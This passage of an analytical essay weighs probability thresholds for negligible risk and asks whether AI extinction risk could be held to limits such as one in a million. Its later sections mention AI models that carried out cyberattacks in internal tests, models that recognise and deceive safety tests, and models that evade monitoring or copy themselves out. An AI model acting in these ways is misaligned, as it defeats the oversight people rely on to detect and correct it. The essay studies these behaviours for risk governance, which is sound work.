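In an expected-value calculation, an outcome's influence is proportional to its probability, with no threshold at one in a million or any other number. Setting the probability to zero removes the outcome from the calculation altogether.

Theories based on rights don't support a threshold either. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette with you for thrills, using a bomb with a one-in-10-million chance of exploding, and it kills you. Philosophers who believe in rights tend to think he wronged you, however unlikely your death was.

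The philosopher John Rawls derived moral rules from an imaginary contract between people who judge each option by its worst possible result. They would consider any result with a probability above zero, so they could not ignore any chance of extinction, however small.

The remaining argument for thresholds is that officials have limited time and brainpower. Saving effort can't be enough by itself, because flipping a coin would save even more. Adler thinks some thresholds are probably justified as rules of thumb, but he knows of no good method for telling which. To calculate whether a shortcut is worth using, an official would have to do the full calculation that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

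This difficulty matters less for extinction than for ordinary hazards. The earlier figure of $80 billion a year for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction takes only a few seconds to calculate. A rule of thumb is useful when the cases it skips are small, but this one is large, and skipping it might save an agency only a few million dollars on a study.

### When negligible risks add up

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, doubt that thresholds help even fallible officials. Their argument depends on how large a population the official should consider. In a world of 8 million villages of 1,000 people, each village might ignore any hazard with less than a 1% yearly chance of killing one of its residents. If a scattered hazard gave each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, the chance of a death in any given village would be about 0.1%. Every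 village would ignore the hazard, and about 8,000 people would die each year.

A test that covers the whole world would reveal those deaths. But Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that the official would then also have to consider future people and other hazards that later officials might approve. Nobody can do this properly, and a test that requires it doesn't save any effort.

Kosonen gives a smaller example of the same problem, in which someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of injury is small enough to ignore. The shot therefore seems good for everybody, but the falling bullet will very probably hit someone.

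Defenders of thresholds can reply that this objection doesn't apply to a risk that everyone shares. If a hazard has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone at once, that is both the chance that it kills someone in a given village and the chance that it kills anyone at all. A threshold therefore gives the same answer for the village and the world, and adding up the risk across people doesn't make any deaths certain.

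Shared risks add up across hazards, however, just as risks do when several companies each meet their own limit. A thousand independent projects that each carried a risk of one in 10 million a year, well below the threshold, would together reach HSE's upper boundary for the public.

Small precautions add up too. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Using 5 million independent systems, each with a one-in-a-million chance, would stop it more than 99% of the time. But if every operator ignored a one-in-a-million chance, no system would be used. She calls the case unrealistic, but a company deciding whether to pay for a slight reduction in extinction risk faces a similar choice.

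Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it hard to dismiss work on reducing extinction risk without also dismissing seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors, because those also usually make no difference. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, rejects the argument that people who ignore very small probabilities should ignore existential risks as too improbable.

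### Dividing one outcome into many

Which outcomes fall below a probability threshold also depends on how finely someone describes them. Suppose AI has a one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction each year, 100 times a one-in-a-million threshold. An analyst could divide that risk into 1,000 equally likely scenarios, each with a different combination of system, country and month. Each scenario would have a probability of one in 10 million, so a regulator who considered them separately would ignore them all.

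The problem is even worse with a scattered hazard, because each possible list of victims is a separate outcome. The probability of any particular list of 8,000 names has more than 51,000 zeros after the decimal point, and even the probability of a year without deaths is far below any plausible threshold. Every possible outcome is therefore too improbable to count, and Beckstead and Thomas point out that it isn't clear what ignoring all of them would mean.

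They describe an improved version called tail discounting, in which the decision-maker ranks outcomes from best to worst and ignores a small slice of probability at each end. Splitting an outcome into many versions no longer matters, because equally bad versions stay together in the ranking. If each slice has a probability of one in 100,000, a regulator would treat the shared hazard as if it killed nobody, while still counting about 8,000 deaths a year from the scattered hazard. The regulator would prefer a one-in-a-million chance of extinction to the certain death of one person.

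Very small changes in probability also become decisive near the edge of the slice. A chance of slightly less than one in 100,000 that everyone dies would count as better than a chance of slightly more than one in 100,000 that a single person dies. Beckstead and Thomas consider this kind of result untenable.

A rule that ignores risks below a threshold has another problem, which Lundgren and Stefánsson illustrate with two paints for a playground. The paints are identical except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer, perhaps only in children with a very rare condition. If that risk is below the threshold, the rule ranks the paints equally, although the safer one is plainly better.

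A regulator could use ignored risks only to break ties, and would then choose the safer of two otherwise equal paints. But if the more dangerous paint cost a dollar less, the regulator would choose that one. If the risk were a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year instead of cancer, the regulator would accept 8,000 expected deaths a year to save a dollar.

A regulator that ignores risks below a threshold can also act inconsistently when a plan has several stages. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a project with a one in 100,000 chance of causing extinction will go ahead only if a trial succeeds, which has a one in 20 chance of happening. Before the trial, the chance that the project causes extinction is one in 2 million, so the regulator approves the plan and pays for the trial. If the trial succeeds, the chance rises to one in 100,000 and the regulator cancels the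 project. The project never goes ahead, whether the trial succeeds or fails, so the money spent on the trial is wasted.

Kosonen considers such problems among the hardest for anyone who ignores small probabilities. In philosophy, a money pump is a series of choices that leads to a sure loss. The regulator could avoid the loss by promising in advance not to cancel, but would then have to run a risk ten times the threshold.

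### Thresholds that fall as the stakes rise

Some philosophers keep a threshold but change what it measures. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, bases it on how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2023) gives three arguments against this view. Smith's threshold would be especially difficult to apply to extinction caused by AI, because nobody has a record of what normally happens after people build systems more capable than themselves.

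Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, reply to defenders who find the principle useful in practice. A threshold might, for example, apply only to risks that officials understand well. Stefánsson and Lundgren had already objected in 2020 that the same problems return whatever level of knowledge a threshold is set for. Limiting the threshold to well-understood risks would probably exclude AI catastrophes anyway, because any estimate of their probability depends heavily on judgement.

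A more promising compromise is to lower the threshold as the number of possible deaths grows. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that any sensible threshold must depend on context. The philosopher Martin Peterson had written that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson ask whether that would still hold in a world of 10²⁰ people, where such a risk would mean 100 million expected deaths.

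Suppose that the threshold for ignoring a risk is one in a million per year for a single death and N times lower for an accident that kills N people. The threshold for an accident that kills 8 billion people is then 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁶ per year. For a hazard with only one possible accident, this is the same as ignoring anything below a millionth of an expected death per year. A regulator could also choose a looser limit, such as one expected death per year.

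The table applies these rules to three yearly probabilities of extinction, assuming a population of 8 billion. The rule in the last row has no threshold and values each expected death at $10 million.

| Rule | 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore probabilities of one in a million or less | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |
| Ignore probabilities below one in 2 quadrillion | Count | Count | Ignore |
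| Lower the threshold in proportion to deaths | Count | Count | Ignore |
| Ignore less than one expected death a year | Count (8,000 deaths) | Ignore (0.8 deaths) | Ignore |
| No threshold | $80 billion a year | $8 million a year | 8 trillionths of a cent a year |

Only the fixed threshold of one in a million allows the largest of these risks to be ignored. The rules give different answers for a risk of 10⁻¹⁰, and the one-death rule's answer would change if the world's population reached 10 billion. At 10⁻³⁰ every threshold gives the same answer, and the calculation without a threshold leads to the same decision in practice, because removing the risk is worth less than a second of anyone's time. People therefore don't need a threshold to avoid acting on every remote possibility, at least if they count only people now alive.

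A limit on expected deaths treats scattered and shared risks alike, but it can still fail when officials divide up the population. If the world were divided into 10,000 districts of 800,000 people, a one-in-a-million annual risk to each person would cause 0.8 expected deaths a year in each district. Under the one-death rule, every district would ignore the risk, even if the hazard would kill everyone on Earth at once. The limit has to apply to the whole population and to the combined risk from similar hazards.

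A threshold that falls in proportion to the stakes also doesn't prevent tiny probabilities from dominating decisions. If someone claimed that 10⁵⁰ future lives depended on avoiding a 10⁻³⁰ risk, the expected loss would be 10²⁰ lives, and both rules based on the number of deaths would count the risk. Cibinel (2023) argues that letting the threshold vary with context can't solve this problem in general, because it either brings back the extreme gambles or leads to circular preferences, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

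A fixed probability threshold excludes the 10⁻³⁰ claim no matter how many lives someone attaches to it, but the threshold can be far lower than one in a million. Monton's threshold of one in 2 quadrillion excludes the claim, and a regulator using it would still have to consider a hazard with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone.

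## What risk criteria for advanced AI say, and whether compliance could be shown

A regulator can apply a threshold, whether it is one in a million or one in 2 quadrillion, only after somebody has estimated how likely the harm is. The companies that build the most advanced AI mostly do not make that estimate. Instead, they decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, test new models for those abilities and require stronger safeguards for any model that has them. Policy researchers call a limit based on abilities a capability threshold.

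### Limits on what a model can do

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Koessler and colleagues note that the companies could define these thresholds by capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways. Most companies defined them by capabilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Outsiders learn a good deal from this about what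 Astra can do, but not how likely anyone is to be harmed.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, takes the same approach to loss of control. A Tier 1 model can reliably finish complex tasks but falls short of expert humans. A Tier 2 model roughly matches an expert and can reliably evade detection by a variety of tests. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls most of this scale exploratory.

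When OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers the scale and probability of harm and adds a safety margin. As a precaution, it may treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold if it can't rule that out. But its account of how it accepts risk doesn't specify what probability of harm would be too high.

OpenAI's framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. HSE also built its criterion for large accidents around 50 deaths, but it added a frequency limit of one in 5,000 per year. OpenAI's figure defines which accidents are severe without limiting how often they may happen. Human extinction and an accident that killed 60 people would both count as severe.

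Anthropic's policy has changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company at first promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic (2026) dropped that unilateral promise in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* instead recommends what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

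Those reports describe likelihood in words rather than numbers. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". (A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers did not intend.) If such misalignment exists, Anthropic considers its safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

Suppose "very unlikely" means one in 50 and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The chance that a model is misaligned and the safeguards would not stop it is then 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. To bring that chance below one in a million with the same safeguards, "very unlikely" would have to mean less than one in 400,000. The 0.8% is not an estimate of extinction risk, because many misaligned models would never cause a catastrophe and most catastrophes would leave survivors. But readers who want to compare Anthropic's conclusion with a numerical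 limit can't tell where it falls in this range.

They can see which way a rating moves. In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", partly because three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests (SC Media, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, 2026).

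### What the European code asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to apply criteria for accepting risk and to leave a safety margin, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). The margin must allow for models that improve after testing, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. Companies must also explain in a report why they decided to release the model.

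The code lets companies express risk estimates in numbers or words. Its examples include a score of "moderate", an "unlikely" event with "high" impact, and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. A company can therefore comply without stating a probability.

Ziosi and colleagues find that capability thresholds are a weak substitute for limits on harm, because the danger also depends on who uses a model, what it is connected to and who might attack. They also find that companies apply the thresholds differently and often leave out the safety margin. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, but only for particular risks. Developers tend to judge each type of risk separately and rarely explain how they would combine them, although risks that each meet a limit can together exceed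 it.

Many companies measure how much risk a model adds to some baseline, and the baseline may be a competitor's latest model. If each new model may be 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one available, then after 25 releases the danger could be almost 11 times its starting level, even though every company kept to its rule. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to slowly boiling a frog. The NRC's ratio has the same weakness, because its baseline can also rise.

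### The case for stating a probability

Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 that a company accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it says how much. It might, for example, accept a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. Setting a limit beforehand makes it harder for the company to persuade itself later that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A limit also helps it spend its safety budget consistently, and doesn't commit it to safeguards that may turn out to be the wrong ones.

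The main argument against such limits is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. A strict limit would also reward companies for producing low estimates, and somebody would have to decide how to weigh the benefits of a technology with thousands of uses. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits as one input to decisions, not as the deciding rule. They think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the limits, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for American airliners.

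Poor estimates are a good reason not to treat a calculated probability as exact, but setting a capability threshold also requires estimating risk. A company that says a model is safe to release below some level of hacking skill has judged the risk at that level, though it hasn't published that judgement in a form that others can compare with their own.

### Numbers that people have proposed for extinction

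Some individuals have been more specific about extinction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the natural risk from asteroids as his guide. With the asteroid estimates given earlier, that would limit AI's yearly chance of causing extinction to between one in a billion and one in 100 million. This limit has the same strengths and weaknesses as the asteroid test.

The physicist Max Tegmark has asked AI companies to calculate, before they build a superintelligence, the chance that they would lose control of it. He calls this chance the Compton constant, after the physicist who reportedly set a risk limit for the first atomic bomb test. He asks only for an estimate, so a company that published a figure of 30% would have met his demand, and somebody else would still have to decide whether 30% was too high.

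Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI that person's "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. As Häggström explains, Aaronson means the total chance from continuing to develop AI, and would not halt development for anything smaller. Spread over a century, 2% is about one in 5,000 per year, twice HSE's upper boundary for the public. Spread over ten years, it is about one in 500. Aaronson hopes that AI will rescue people from other dangers, and anyone who doubts this should choose a lower figure. The limits from Jones's model, which balances the risk against growth and longer lives, also vary widely with its assumptions.

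Häggström says only that his own Faust parameter is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. He adds that developers should have to show that the risk is small, rather than critics having to prove it is large.

In September 2026, a public argument about much larger figures followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, told the BBC that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate".

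| Person | Figure | Limit or estimate | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸, on the asteroid estimates above | Limit | Extinction, per year |
| Scott Aaronson | 2% | Limit | Extinction, from all continued AI development |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | Estimate | Extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | Estimate | Extinction, no period given |
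| Elon Musk | up to 20% | Estimate | AI catastrophe, no period given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Estimate | Things going "really, really badly" |

A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% per year if the risk is constant. That is the same rate as in Jones's growth model and at least a million times the asteroid level. The 10% also exceeds Aaronson's 2% limit, so someone who accepts both Hubinger's estimate and that limit should want AI development to stop.

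The other estimates are harder to compare. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control to others. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, while the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%. Hinton says that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". The guesses vary too widely to establish the risk, but they matter for the burden of proof, because a regulator has no good reason to start by assuming a risk of one in a million when informed people's answers range from nearly zero to nearly certain.

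### A limit for each release

Aaronson's 2% covers all AI development, and Häggström warns against allowing another 2% for each release. If each release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, the total chance would reach 18% after 10 releases and 87% after 100.

To keep the total risk at 2%, a regulator would have to divide it among releases. With 35 releases, each could have a risk of only about one in 1,700. Under a yearly limit of one in 100 million, if all companies combined made 50 releases a year, each release could have a risk of only one in 5 billion. Someone would also have to say how many releases there will be, and reduce existing companies' allowances whenever a new company enters the market.

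Risk accumulates most across releases when each release's risk is independent of the others. Suppose instead that every company trains its models by the same method, which has a 2% chance of producing dangerous hidden goals, and that if it does, the first model released will cause the catastrophe. If the first release goes well, the later ones are safe, and the total risk stays at 2% however many there are. This reasoning applies only if later models resemble earlier ones. A method that works for a weak model may fail for a stronger one, so a run of safe releases is limited evidence that the next will be safe.

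Counting releases also misses models that companies use only internally. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. A system that could escape human control might do so at that stage, so a limit also has to cover training and internal use.

### A system that just meets one in a million

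Imagine an AI system that everyone on Earth uses. Each year its scattered errors, such as bad medical advice, give each person a chance of death of 5 in 10 million. The system also has a yearly chance of 5 in 10 million of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone. Each person's individual risk is the sum of the two, one in a million, so the system just meets a one-in-a-million limit. (The chance that both would kill the same person in the same year is about one in 4 trillion, too small to matter here.)

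With 8 billion people, each half of the risk adds 4,000 expected deaths a year. The table applies separate limits, worked out in earlier sections, to the shared half.

| Test | Highest yearly risk allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk from both causes | 10⁻⁶ | Just passes |
| Shared risk, upper asteroid estimate | 10⁻⁸ | 50 times too high |
| Shared risk, lower asteroid estimate | 10⁻⁹ | 500 times too high |
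| Shared risk, one expected death a year | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4,000 times too high |
| Shared risk, British societal line | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 400,000 times too high |

To pass the upper asteroid test, the developer would have to cut the shared risk to one in 100 million. Each person's total risk would fall only from 1 to 0.51 in a million, a change that would matter little under an individual limit.

A single combined limit also lets the developer offset a higher risk of extinction by reducing scattered errors. If the developer eliminated those errors, it would save about 4,000 lives a year. It could then double the chance of extinction, to one in a million, and the system would still meet the limit.

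Death statistics would make the system look safer than it is. After a year, a regulator would probably count between about 3,870 and 4,130 deaths from scattered errors and conclude that the individual risk was half the limit. The regulator might then let the company double the system's use. The count would be accurate, but it would not measure the other half of the risk.

A separate limit needs a rule for which events count as shared. If it covered only events that killed everyone, it would miss a catastrophe that left a few thousand survivors. If it covered every event with more than 50 deaths, as in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, a limit of one in 100 million would apply equally to a bad bus crash caused by software and to extinction. An F-N line avoids a single cut-off because the allowed frequency falls gradually as the number of deaths rises. The individual limit could be kept to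 protect people who bear more than their share of the scattered errors.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Suppose the company responds with a detailed argument that the chance of its system killing everyone is really one in a trillion per year, just inside the British line. The regulator has to consider the possibility that the argument contains a mistake. Toby Ord and two other researchers, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

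P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure the company reports. P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is the probability the regulator would assign without the argument. It is not 100%, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe if it is, then

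P(X) = 10⁻¹² × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The argument was meant to establish a risk of one in a trillion, but it supports only about one in a million. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument. If the company revised the argument to reach one in a quintillion, the total would hardly change. The regulator would learn more from a check that made a mistake less likely.

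| Yearly risk if the argument is flawed | 1 in 100 chance of a flaw | 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw | 1 in 100,000 chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ |

These figures leave out the company's own estimate, which is too small to affect any of them.

Hubinger's estimate corresponds to the top row. A regulator who shared it would need an argument with less than a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed to support a one-in-a-million limit. To support the upper asteroid level, that chance would have to be less than one in a million. Few arguments about new technology are that reliable. The physicists who calculated an upper limit on the risk from the Brookhaven collider revised their figures by a factor of ten, even though they were working with well-tested theories.

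A regulator who agrees with LeCun would start much lower in the table and accept a weaker argument. The formula doesn't settle which of them is right. It follows from the ordinary rules of probability, so critics can dispute only the numbers that go into it. Nobody can measure the chance that an argument about an unfamiliar system is flawed, so the result is a judgement. But the formula is still useful because it shows that claiming a risk far below the chance of a mistake adds almost no reassurance.

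### Using a limit as a design target

Engineers can design for a risk of one in 100 million even if nobody can confirm it. Koessler and colleagues suggest choosing an acceptable risk, mapping the ways a model could cause harm, and setting thresholds at the capabilities where the risk would exceed that level. The same analysis indicates which safeguards are strong enough. The NRC similarly turns its goal for individual risk into a limit of one large early release of radiation in 100,000 years.

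Suppose an AI catastrophe requires a model to develop dangerous goals, get past its safeguards, and then cause harm that nobody can contain. If each stage has a one in 100 chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the overall chance is one in a million. To reach one in 100 million, each stage would need a chance of about one in 460. Dividing the risk into stages gives separate teams definite targets and lets an outsider see which stage has the weakest evidence.

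However, the calculation includes only the routes to catastrophe that somebody has thought of. A developer can also lower the total by adding a stage to a route and assuming that it is hard to pass. These weaknesses support Koessler and colleagues' advice to let such limits inform decisions without making them the sole test. A target of one in 100 million may improve a design even if the finished system falls well short of it, provided the company doesn't claim to have met it.

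### Limiting the warning signs

Regulators could also limit events that would probably come before a catastrophe, such as a model copying itself to an outside computer, switching off its monitoring or attacking another organisation's systems. People can count these events, and small ones leave survivors who can investigate. The cyberattacks by Anthropic's models are an example, and the company changed its rating in response.

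Suppose such incidents happen ten times a year. To keep the chance of extinction below one in 100 million per year, each incident must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of growing into a catastrophe. If the developer cut incidents to one every ten years, the limit per incident would be one in 10 million. Halving the number of incidents halves the total risk, as long as the remaining ones are no more dangerous.

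The weak point is estimating how often incidents lead to catastrophe. If 100 incidents pass without disaster, we can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of disaster per incident is below about 3%, which is far above one in 10 million. The most capable systems might also hide the warning signs, so reported incidents could fall because models are safer or because they are better at hiding problems. Companies would have a reason not to report incidents. Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports and may record whatever got the most publicity.

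A limit on incidents is still easier to enforce than a limit on extinction risk, and breaking it is a clear reason to stop and investigate. But meeting the limit would show only that the warning signs were rare.

### Requiring several lines of evidence

The formula for flawed arguments is a reason to ask for more than one argument. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk is one in 1,000 when both are flawed, the total falls to one in a billion. But if both arguments rely on an assumption that has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, the total is about one in 10 million, a hundred times higher.

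Anthropic's report has this layered structure. Anthropic bases its view that undetected, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained the new models, and tests of those models. It judges that each one alone supports only a conclusion of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". It also lists as a limitation that its models may recognise when they are being tested more often than it believes.

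Suppose four checks would each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time. If they fail independently, all four miss it in 0.8% of cases. If there is also a 5% chance that the model can recognise and deceive every check, the figure rises to about 5.8%. Adding a fifth check of the same kind would barely help.

Häggström takes this objection further. He argues that testing a model that can deceive its testers is circular, because the results are trustworthy only if the model is already honest. Also, no finite set of tests can cover every situation the model will meet. OpenAI's Tier 2 describes a model capable of such deception, one that reliably evades detection across a variety of evaluations. Tests can therefore give good evidence that a weak model is safe, but much poorer evidence about the models for which a limit on extinction risk would matter most. Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's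 cooperation, such as physical isolation or an examination of its internal workings, would help more.

OpenAI has moved towards layered protection. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes isolating models during research, monitoring them when staff use them and adding protections before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says companies should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, it says, the documents would amount to full safety cases, but it calls these an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

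Supporters of safety cases value them because the developer must set out the whole argument, so critics can challenge particular steps. Some would use them to argue that the chance of catastrophe during a given period is below a stated limit. Ziosi and colleagues question whether the method suits a technology that changes as fast as AI. Engineers developed it for mature systems with well-understood faults, and a polished safety case could create false confidence about dangers that nobody has identified.

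The rules must also settle what happens if the evidence falls short. Miotti and Wasil, two campaigners for AI regulation, propose in *Taking control* (2023) that companies may not run a dangerous project until they have shown that the extinction risk is acceptably low. They don't name an acceptable level, and they misdescribe the American nuclear goal as a 0.1% chance of raising cancer risks. The real goal lets reactors add 0.1% to the existing cancer risk, which comes to one in 500,000 per year. Anyone who copied their version would allow 500 times as much.

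Miotti and Wasil admit that AI experts don't know how to provide the evidence they ask for, so their rule would for now ban the most powerful systems. They accept this and would confine research on those systems to a single international institution. A critic can object that the delay would cost lives that AI might have saved, but if systems were allowed because nobody could measure their risk, companies would have the most freedom to build the systems they understood least.
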